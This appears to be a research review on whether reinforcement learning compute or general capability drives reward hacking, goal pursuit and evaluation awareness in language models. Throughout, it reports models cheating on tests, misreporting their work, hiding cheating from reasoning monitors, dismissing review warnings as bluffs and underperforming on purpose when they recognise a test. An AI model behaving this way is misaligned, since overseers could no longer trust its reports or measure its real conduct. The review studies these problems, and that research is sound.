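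*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) attributes the fall in reward hacking to better environments, clearer reward signals and active monitoring. Anthropic has not published how much RL either generation received, and nobody has measured how much each change contributed. But the fall also appears on ImpossibleBench, an outside benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The newer models were more capable, so greater capability doesn't always bring more cheating.

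That fall is more informative than a low rate in a single model, because the same company appears to have found a cause, changed its training and got less of the behaviour. The fall fits the view that the content of the reward matters more than the amount of RL. But Opus 4.1 still cheated on half of the software repairs with contradictory tests in the same benchmark, so the fall doesn't show that hacking is solved.

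Later Claude models have mostly continued the decline. Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6 in all four comparisons in the table. Models' false reports about their own work during RL also became rarer, falling from 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 in environments used for both.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports results from an unfinished independent benchmark of cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and almost never in most environments. Opus 5.5, the next lowest, cheated about 30% of the time.

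Zhong and colleagues found a smaller improvement between OpenAI's model generations than between Anthropic's, and GPT-5 had the highest cheating rate of the models they tested on the altered SWE-bench tasks. Across all companies, models with higher scores on the original software benchmark generally cheated more.

### Finding flaws and hiding cheats

A newer model can have a higher hacking rate than an older one even if it is much less likely to exploit the flaws it finds. Suppose the older model finds the flaw in a task in 10% of attempts and exploits it in half of those, for a hacking rate of 5%. If the newer model finds the flaw in 60% of attempts and exploits it in a fifth of those, its rate is 12%. In Anthropic's computer-use environments, newer models found loopholes that older ones had missed.

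ImpossibleBench reduces this problem by showing models the tests and letting them edit the files, so at least one way to cheat is easy to find. But models cheated more often on the altered versions of easier tasks, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the software. Cheating rates are therefore best compared between models that can all find a way to cheat.

A low rate can also mislead, because a model may hide its cheating. Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed the intention. Monitors also miss cheating by models that haven't been trained to hide it. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Claude monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on short puzzles but only 42–65% on the software repairs. One monitor accepted a model's explanation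 that its change preserved "backward compatibility", although the change contradicted the task.

The same caution applies to Fable 5.2's low rate. In the attempts that the grader marked as cheating, the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers its solution used. The model's explanations had at first made these attempts look like false alarms to peralice. The model also exploited a flawed task from another benchmark. In peralice's tentative view, Fable 5.2 generally lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The large improvement may be limited to situations that look like deliberate tests.

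Repairs to the training environments can also lower a measured rate without changing the model's inclinations. If a company blocks every route to the hidden answers, rewarded cheating drops to zero even for a model that tries constantly. Adding new environments can likewise raise a rate without changing the model's inclinations. Anthropic's checker for misuse of passwords and other credentials never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes across the full training mix. Rates measured during training are therefore weak evidence about a model's inclinations unless the tasks stay the same. Repairs can still improve the model, because they stop RL from rewarding the behaviour, as seems to have happened with Claude 4.

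### How far the evidence on dose goes

There is strong evidence that more RL increases hacking when a task has a flaw the model can exploit and cheating earns more reward than honest work. In the experiments with planted loopholes and faulty checkers, hacking rose quickly at first and then leveled off near its maximum. Doubling an already large RL budget might therefore add little hacking unless it exposed the model to new flaws.

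Among released models, Grok 4 is the strongest evidence for a link between RL's share of compute and reward hacking. It had the highest exploit rate in the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, and xAI had described its RL compute as about equal to its pretraining compute. But none of the other frontier models in the comparison has a published share, and different environments or less training against bad behaviour could also explain Grok 4's rate. The decline in hacking at Anthropic is evidence against a link if its RL budgets grew over the same period, which is likely but unconfirmed. The public data show no simple rise in hacking from one generation to the next, but they don't rule out an effect of RL compute that better environments have so far offset.

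## What the measurements show about situational awareness

In the two best-documented training runs, OpenAI's o3 and the open model Olmo 3 mentioned tests and graders more often as RL progressed. The ability to tell a test from ordinary use starts before RL, and researchers can detect it in Olmo's base model. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, which makes the evidence on goal-directedness and reward hacking harder to interpret.

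### Quizzes, judgements, remarks and probes

*Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), by Rudolf Laine and colleagues, introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions. Some ask a model to recognise its own writing or predict its own behaviour. Others ask whether a prompt came from an internal test or a real user. All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks. Chat models scored higher than the base models they came from on these questions, but not on general knowledge. Post-training had therefore improved situational awareness separately from general ability, at a time when it included little RL on long tasks.

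*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each, and asked models to classify them. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if a model gives three tests probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 of being tests, and gives two real conversations 0.5 and 0.2, it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.83, while the human baseline was 0.92.

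Asking a model whether it is being tested puts the idea of a test into its context, so researchers also count the remarks about testing that models make unprompted, usually by having another model read their written reasoning. These counts miss whatever the model doesn't write down, so researchers also use probes, which measure its internal activity. A simple probe takes the difference between a model's average activity on test-like prompts and on ordinary ones, then measures how far a new prompt's activity lies in that direction. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

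Probe results often don't match what models say about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the two in six open-weight models. At each model's best layer, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty questions showed no sign of awareness, and the models were hardly more likely to remark on being tested when given the prompts that the probe rated as most test-like. The probe may also be detecting something other than awareness, because the ordinary prompts came from real chats and the tests from published benchmarks, so they differed in wording and subject too.

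### Why either stage could raise awareness

Pretraining text contains published benchmarks, papers about testing AI models, and news stories about models that misbehaved in tests. A model that predicts such text well has to learn what a test looks like. This fits Pachocki's forecast that awareness will grow as pretraining loss falls.

RL can make that knowledge useful even when the model isn't cheating. If a task asks for a program to sort names and doesn't mention capital letters, a model that reasons about what the hidden tests might check is more likely to handle capitals and pass.

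The two sources can combine. In its reasoning during alignment tests, o3 often used the word "Redwood" for almost anything to do with deception or evaluation. The word apparently comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. RL is unlikely to have produced the name on its own, but it may have made the associations behind it more useful.

### Model size

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, ran probes on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested the probes on 400 prompts from Laine and colleagues' dataset. The larger the model, the better its best probe separated tests from ordinary use, and the trend followed a power law.

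The word "predictably" is too strong for this evidence. The researchers left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the main analysis because their results looked anomalous, possibly through contamination with benchmark data, and awareness didn't rise with size in those models. The four remaining families included only one size of GPT-OSS and two sizes each of Phi-3 and Llama. The method also takes the best result from any layer, which gives larger models more chances of a high score because they usually have more layers. All the models had been through post-training, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

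### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Olmo 3 allows a better comparison because its developer published the model at each stage of training. Heidari and colleagues asked each version 1,000 honesty questions, three times each, and used GPT-5.4 to check the answers for signs of awareness.

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
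| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final model, after RL | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Almost all of these signs were weak or ambiguous. The rise during RL is clear in the larger model but could be chance in the smaller one. The probes could already separate tests from ordinary prompts in the base models. They did so better after supervised fine-tuning, and their accuracy then changed little. RL thus seems to have made the larger Olmo more likely to mention a test, but not much better at recognising one.

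An Alignment Forum post, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, looked at more points within the RL stage. It builds on work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1. The two 32-billion-parameter models share their pretraining, fine-tuning and RL data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RL. Its outputs mentioned the possibility of a test nearly twice as often as Olmo 3's.

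The post tested Olmo 3.1 at ten RL checkpoints, with eight attempts at each of 444 harmful requests. Remarks about tests became about 1.5 times as common on average, though the rise was uneven. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic requests, they became at least twice as common. This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of the amount of RL, because the base model and the earlier training stayed the same.

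Supervised fine-tuning also raised the rate, probably because the model imitated its example answers. DeepSeek-R1 had written those examples, and 21% of its answers to a sample of safety prompts mentioned a possible test. Preference training then cut the rate sharply, even though the preferred answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones (8% against 1.6%). The drop may have occurred because the preferred answers still mentioned tests much less often than R1's did. So a model can acquire awareness through distillation without any RL on that model, and another kind of post-training can remove much of it.

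### Reasoning about graders in o3

The largest published rise in measured situational awareness during RL appears in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025). The study compared early and late checkpoints from part of o3's capabilities RL, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training tasks was an alignment test.

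Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked more closely at the same run. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's story. It became more common in both alignment and capability tests. Remarks about *alignment* tests stayed at zero in the capability tests, so the model wasn't simply calling everything an alignment test.

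Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise either. In a task that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming grew steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives did make a difference. In another task, remarks about evaluation became more frequent over training when the model learned that a high quiz score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the problem to picking a number. The prompt might ask for an even number while a stray piece of text implied that the grader rewarded odd ones. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. But it ignored hints that called the number a "cost" or a "loss", so it wasn't following every piece of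 stray text. Warnings that humans would review its reasoning didn't completely stop the behavior, and in some attempts its reasoning included the conclusion that the warning was a bluff.

A model that reasons about a grader may not be acting on the grader's wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented documents like those used in the work on o3's honesty. Some copies of a model learned that the grader likes a certain coding style and that the user or OpenAI's leadership doesn't, while other copies learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two groups use that style, so if the first uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points. The gap tended to grow over several checkpoints of o3's RL, while similar gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. To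 check the method, the researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

OpenAI finished pretraining the underlying model before this RL began, so pretraining can't explain the changes in o3. Greater skill might still explain them, since RL also made the model more capable. OpenAI hasn't published the compute used between the checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell how much RL it took to produce the rise. The result may also depend on the training recipe, since vigji found no reward-seeking effect in Olmo 3.

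Safety training can also raise awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, says that some of the anti-scheming training at least doubled it. Remarks about evaluation increased even though the researchers had removed examples that mentioned it from the training data. Hobbhahn believes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike o3, became more aware mostly during alignment training. A small amount of RL could therefore make a model more aware if it consisted of scenarios that resemble safety tests. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition might help separate these causes.

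### Rates in recent Claude models

Hobbhahn first saw unprompted remarks about being tested in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in about 1–2% of cases. By Sonnet 4.5, the rate in behavioural audits was 10–15%, according to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 conflict. Anthropic reported more remarks than for Opus 4.7 or Mythos, but its automated auditing tool, Petri, showed the opposite. *claude opus 4 8 the system card*, a commentary on the release, notes that Anthropic thought the Petri result was wrong.

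In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos Preview, more than nine in ten turns with clear internal signs of evaluation awareness contained no remark about it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card, reports that internal activity alone suggested awareness in 6.5% of turns, while both the activity and the text did in 0.3%.

The newest figures use a stricter standard. A judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card includes little about how those choices changed or in which direction.

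These audits use staged situations, and awareness seems to be far rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The Claude figures can't be used to separate the effects of RL from those of pretraining either, because Anthropic doesn't publish the compute budget for either stage and the later models are more capable overall.

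### How awareness distorts the other measurements

Suppose a model cheats on 20% of the tasks it believes are real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one test in ten, researchers will measure a cheating rate of about 18%. If its successor recognises six in ten but is otherwise identical, they will measure about 9%, even though users would see no improvement.

Telling a model that its task is part of a benchmark can greatly change how often it cheats. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore doubled the apparent improvement between the two models, from 23 points to 46. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and the line may have acted as a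 hint to behave well.

Goal-directedness scores have a similar weakness. Everitt and colleagues' score comes out too high if a model does badly on the separate ability test, which a model might do deliberately if it recognises the test. The released o3 sometimes held back in the task where a high score would block deployment. It misbehaved in 10.8% of attempts at that task, up from 1.7% at the late RL checkpoint, and metagaming more than doubled.

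However, awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. During o3's RL, metagaming rose in a task about falsifying answers to a safety board, but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began. A model's view of a test's purpose may matter more than whether it notices the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits.

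The problem has already affected safety assessments. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to judge one frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable.

### Experiments that suppress awareness

The most direct test of whether awareness affects behaviour is to remove the awareness. In the anti-scheming study, covert behaviour increased when the researchers edited remarks about evaluation out of the model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Both effects were partial. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may still be aware after the visible remarks are removed.

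Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. According to Hobbhahn, suppressing activity linked to fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more. The effect was smaller in Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that steering modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic also offered an innocent explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users.

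*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models left its self-preservation score almost unchanged, while increasing awareness cut the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The model had mentioned tests in only 0.8% of its reasoning traces to begin with, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

All the steering results share a weakness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the activity researchers suppress may overlap with the activity behind refusals. Steering could then make a model more compliant directly, regardless of any awareness of being tested. The neurons the paper identified were involved in both evaluation awareness and refusals.

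Editing the reasoning avoids that overlap but may leave the awareness intact. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then removed every remark about tests that they could detect from the models' reasoning. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen model 65 points more often. The experiment shows that a model can stop mentioning tests and still treat them differently, but not how common such habits are, because the researchers trained this one in deliberately.

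## Whether compute share predicts behaviour once capability is held fixed

Models that get more RL usually also become more capable, so capability might explain everything that looks like an effect of RL. On this common-cause view, general capability drives all three behaviours. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes per step, so it looks more persistent. It also spots more flaws in its tests and knows more about how researchers test models. If this view is right, two equally capable models should behave alike, even if one became capable through a better base model and the other through heavier RL.

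The history of the field makes this view hard to rule out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures sped up at around the time reasoning models appeared. But heavier RL, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months. If hacking rose in that period, we can't tell from the date alone which change was responsible.

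The common-cause view is compatible with RL making models behave worse, because RL is one of the causes of capability. Suppose every 10 points on some capability index add 4 percentage points to a model's hacking rate, however the model gained them. A company that uses RL to raise capability by 10 points would then raise the hacking rate by 4 percentage points, but RL share would add nothing to a forecast that already used capability. The view conflicts only with Kaplan's fear that capability from RL leads to worse behaviour than the same capability from pretraining.

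### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan's December 2026 article put pretraining loss beside an index of finished models' capability. The table uses the values that 机器之心 gives.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 0.279 | 130 |
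| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | About 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 0.279 | 140.5 |

The index, AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that estimates a model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In a common form of the method, which Epoch AI used for a mathematics index, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

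$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a_j = 1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Researchers then rescale ability to convenient numbers, so a gap of 5 points is meaningful only in comparison with other gaps.

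The losses are comparable only within one company, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. AECI relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks that overlap little with the public data, and an online summary titled *Epoch AI* warns against comparing AECI scores directly with Epoch AI's own. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic describes its evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

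Even so, the OpenAI rows show a large gain that pretraining loss doesn't explain. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss, and o3 scored another 6.5 points higher. The improvement came from something after pretraining, which could be RL, but could also be fine-tuning examples, distilled data or the extra reasoning a model does before it answers.

Comparing models with equal loss therefore isolates the effect of later training fairly well, but it doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of capability. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss as Claude 3.6 Sonnet but scored 7.6 points higher. If we compare only those two models, the newer one's habit of cheating on software tests could come from either its RL or its greater capability.

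### GPT-4.5 against o1

A better comparison would use models with similar capability but different RL training, and the closest public pair is GPT-4.5 and o1. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model when it came out in February 2025. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the model's post-training as new supervision techniques combined with supervised fine-tuning and RL from human feedback, similar to the methods used for GPT-4o. o1 had a weaker base model, as measured by loss, and learned to reason through RL. OpenAI hasn't published how much RL compute either model used.

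GPT-4.5 and o1 are imperfectly matched in capability. GPT-4.5 scores 5.5 points below o1 on AECI, which is over a third of the gap between GPT-4o and o1, and OpenAI reports that GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 on most tests of dangerous capabilities. GPT-4o is a useful third comparison because it was less capable than GPT-4.5 but had similar post-training.

| Evaluation | What it measures | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
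|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Skill at long tasks | Shorter | About 30 minutes | Longer |
| Apollo Research's scheming tests | Covert pursuit of an assigned goal | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Developer's instructions against the user's | Keeping to instructions | 68% | 76% | 78% |
| Tutor told to withhold an answer | Keeping to instructions | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| Secret phrase | Keeping to instructions | 74% | 86% | 91% |
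| Secret password | Keeping to instructions | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| StrongReject | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | 37% | 34% | 87% |

Only the scheming tests are directly relevant to one of the three behaviours. Apollo Research told each model to pursue a goal strongly, for instance "at all costs", in situations where scheming was the most effective way to reach it. This tests a model's ability to scheme on request more than its inclination to scheme.

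The models' scheming scores rise with their capability. o1's lead over GPT-4.5 fits both the common-cause view and the view that RL trains models to pursue goals. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o is more informative because GPT-4.5 did not receive the reasoning RL that o1 did. A better base model apparently raised the score without that training, although the new supervision techniques could have contributed.

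Finding an extra effect of RL requires knowing whether o1's lead is bigger than its capability predicts. GPT-4.5's AECI score is 65% of the way from GPT-4o's to o1's. If a behaviour changed linearly with capability, GPT-4.5 should also be about 65% of the way from GPT-4o to o1 on that behaviour. The published summary of the scheming tests gives only the models' order, so this check isn't possible for them.

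The comparison is possible for the four instruction-keeping tests, which resemble holding to an assigned goal under pressure to abandon it. GPT-4.5's scores are 80%, 71%, 71% and 47% of the way from GPT-4o's to o1's, or 67% on average. That is very close to what capability alone would predict, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 specifically to put system instructions above user messages. On StrongReject, GPT-4.5 scored slightly below GPT-4o despite a 10-point gain in general capability, while o1 scored far above both. Even among these three models from one company, only some behaviours seem to follow capability.

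The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o1 lacks data on reward hacking and situational awareness. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested reward hacking in newer OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5, and the 16 models in the original Situational Awareness Dataset study predate GPT-4.5 and o1.

Matching on a general index can also hide a difference in agentic skill. GPT-4.5 scores about 4 points higher on AECI than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, officially Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). But in METR's results, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the Claude model could complete longer tasks. METR tested an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 with software tuned for o1, which may have lowered its result. Still, matching models on AECI would produce different pairs from matching them on time horizon.

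### Changing capability without changing the training

Users can make many reasoning models more capable without changing their weights, by letting them reason for longer. The amount of RL compute, its share of training compute and the training environments all stay the same. If capability drives hacking, hacking should rise with the reasoning budget.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran this test on six models. For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low setting allowed 2,480 tokens of reasoning and the high setting 16,000. All six models exploited the tasks more often at the high setting, though the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one task on which more reasoning reduced cheating, and the two Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, with no reasoning. These results weakly support the common-cause view. The exploits were designed to need little skill, so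 extra capability may have contributed little.

The Olmo 3 results are harder to reconcile with the view that a more capable model will pursue goals more. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final 32-billion-parameter model, exploits and signs of evaluation awareness became more common, while instrumental behaviour became rarer. A single cause that increases all of these behaviours can't produce that pattern. A limit on response length may explain part of the fall in instrumental behaviour, but even no change would fit that view poorly.

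Kaplan also published automated audit scores for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that entered post-training together. Lower scores are better, and the models scored 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Misbehaviour fell as the base models became larger and stronger. Kaplan attributes this to stronger base models generalising better from alignment training.

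So capability may reduce some kinds of misbehaviour when the training aims against them. But Kaplan cautioned, 机器之心 reports, that Fable 5.2 also scored highest for evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. RL's share of compute could also have fallen across the series. If all four models generated similar amounts of text in RL and the larger ones were pretrained on more, the largest model would have had the smallest share. Anthropic hasn't published the amounts of text used in either stage.

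### Why share is a poor variable

A model trained with 10^25 FLOPs of pretraining and 10^24 of RL has an RL compute share of 9%. A model trained with 10^26 FLOPs of pretraining and 5×10^24 of RL has had five times as much RL, but its share is only 5%. If selection by outcomes makes models goal-directed, ranking these two by share puts them in the wrong order, because the second has had more of that selection.

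RL's share of compute would be the natural measure if behaviour depended on a balance between habits from human text and habits from reward, as Byrnes's argument suggests. But compute is a bad measure of where abilities came from. RL also comes after pretraining, and an extra trillion tokens of pretraining doesn't make the RL updates any smaller. Shen and colleagues' chess scaling law uses the absolute amount of RL compute instead of its share.

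Absolute RL compute is a better measure than RL's share of compute, but the same amount can still cover very different training runs. At 8 FLOPs per active parameter per token, 10^24 FLOPs would let a model with 37 billion active parameters generate about 3.4 trillion tokens. That is enough for about 340 million attempts averaging 10,000 tokens, or 3.4 million averaging a million tokens. With 512 attempts per update, as in R1-Zero's training, the first run would have about 660,000 updates and the second about 6,600. A model with ten times as many active parameters would get a tenth as many attempts and updates in each case.

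The number of updates is closer to the mechanism, because each update can reinforce some behaviours over others. The number of attempts also matters, because with more attempts the model finds more rare strategies by chance. Neither number shows which behaviours training selected for. Training on single-turn problems, for example, does little to reward persistence.

Task length should therefore predict persistence better than any measure of compute, at least until persistence is common. The most useful predictor of reward hacking would be the share of reward the model earns by cheating, because this determines whether more training makes cheating more or less common. Evaluation awareness probably depends on how often thinking about the grader helps and whether some training scenarios look like safety tests. A forecast would combine the mix of environments, which gives the direction of change,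 with the number of updates, which affects its size.

This makes compute share a poor summary of a training run, but it is one of the few figures outsiders sometimes get. Companies publish even less about their training environments.

### The statistical limit

One could try to separate share from capability with a regression across released models, predicting hacking from both at once. The difficulty is that the two tend to rise together. With $n$ models, the standard error on the effect of share is

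$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n-1}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the variation in hacking that neither share nor capability explains, $s$ is the standard deviation of share across models, and $r$ is the correlation between share and capability. If $r$ is 0.9, the last factor is $1/\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 2.3. The estimate is then about 2.3 times as uncertain as it would be if share and capability were uncorrelated, and getting the same precision would take about 5.3 times as many models.

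Only six models have a public figure that compares RL or post-training compute with pretraining. Suppose somebody measured hacking in all six and the unexplained variation was 10 percentage points. If the correlation between share and capability were $r = 0.9$, the standard error would be about 10 points for each standard deviation of share. Six models and three fitted numbers leave three degrees of freedom, so the 95% margin would be about 33 points, and a real effect of 20 points would be indistinguishable from zero. A 5-point margin would take about 85 models.

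Those figures are valid only if the compute shares are accurate, which they aren't. Estimates for R1 range from about 0.5% of pretraining compute to 20%, and the figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Composer 1.5 cover all post-training rather than reinforcement learning alone. Random errors in a variable usually make its effect look smaller, and a regression can attribute some of that effect to a correlated variable that is measured more accurately. In a study of released models, capability could therefore appear to explain everything simply because it is measured more accurately than compute share.

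Collecting more benchmarks for the same six models wouldn't solve this. Better measurements of hacking would reduce $\sigma$ but wouldn't weaken the correlation between share and capability. An experimenter can weaken that correlation by choosing how to train models.

### The experiment that would decide it

The experiment would start from one base model and run RL on two sets of environments. Both sets would contain the same tasks, but one would have working checks and the other would have loopholes in a known fraction of its checks. Researchers would save the model at regular intervals to get checkpoints with different amounts of RL, and would measure capability, goal-directedness, reward hacking and situational awareness at each one.

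Each condition would need several training runs, because runs with identical rewards and compute can produce models with opposite habits, as the suggestion-following experiments with a small Qwen model showed. The tests would also have to be kept out of training and resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

The hardest part of testing this is making the control, a copy of the base model trained by imitation until it is as capable as the RL model. It has to learn from solutions written by people, because examples from a model trained with RL would pass on that model's habits, and keeping only the base model's own successful attempts is itself selection by outcome. Human solutions are scarce for tasks of several hundred turns, so the control might never match the most heavily trained RL model, but researchers could compare it with an earlier checkpoint of that model with equal capability.

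| View | RL model against equally capable imitation | Clean against flawed environments | As RL continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL builds goal pursuit | RL model higher on all three | Higher than imitation in both | Rises, then levels off |
| RL brings out what was there | Similar if both bring out the same character | Differ if they bring out different characters | Changes mostly early |
| The content of the reward decides | Depends on the environments | Hacking rises only with flawed ones | The gap widens, then levels off |
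| General capability drives everything | The same | The same at equal capability | Follows capability |

Experiments on a single base model can test the effect of the amount of RL compute but not its share of training compute, because with pretraining fixed, the share rises whenever the amount does. Repeating the experiment from an earlier and a later pretraining checkpoint would separate the two effects. Researchers could then compare models with equal RL compute and different shares, or equal shares and different RL compute.

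Shen and colleagues come closest to this design. They varied pretraining and RL separately, but measured only performance. Apollo Research has verified its Trait Selection Decomposition across several RL pipelines. Applying this framework to the clean and flawed runs could help explain why a behaviour became more common.

For the behaviours themselves, Olmo 3 comes closest to the experiment. Its fine-tuned version learned reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, so it resembles an imitation control, though it copied RL-trained teachers and was less capable than the final model. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, exploits rose 32% in the Olmo pair, the smallest rise of the four pairs, and at least 56% in the pairs that started from ordinary chat models. Imitation may already have produced part of the increase in Olmo. Olmo's training lacked the experiment's flawed environments,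 but the developer published the intermediate versions, so another group could run RL from the same fine-tuned model with loopholes in the checks.
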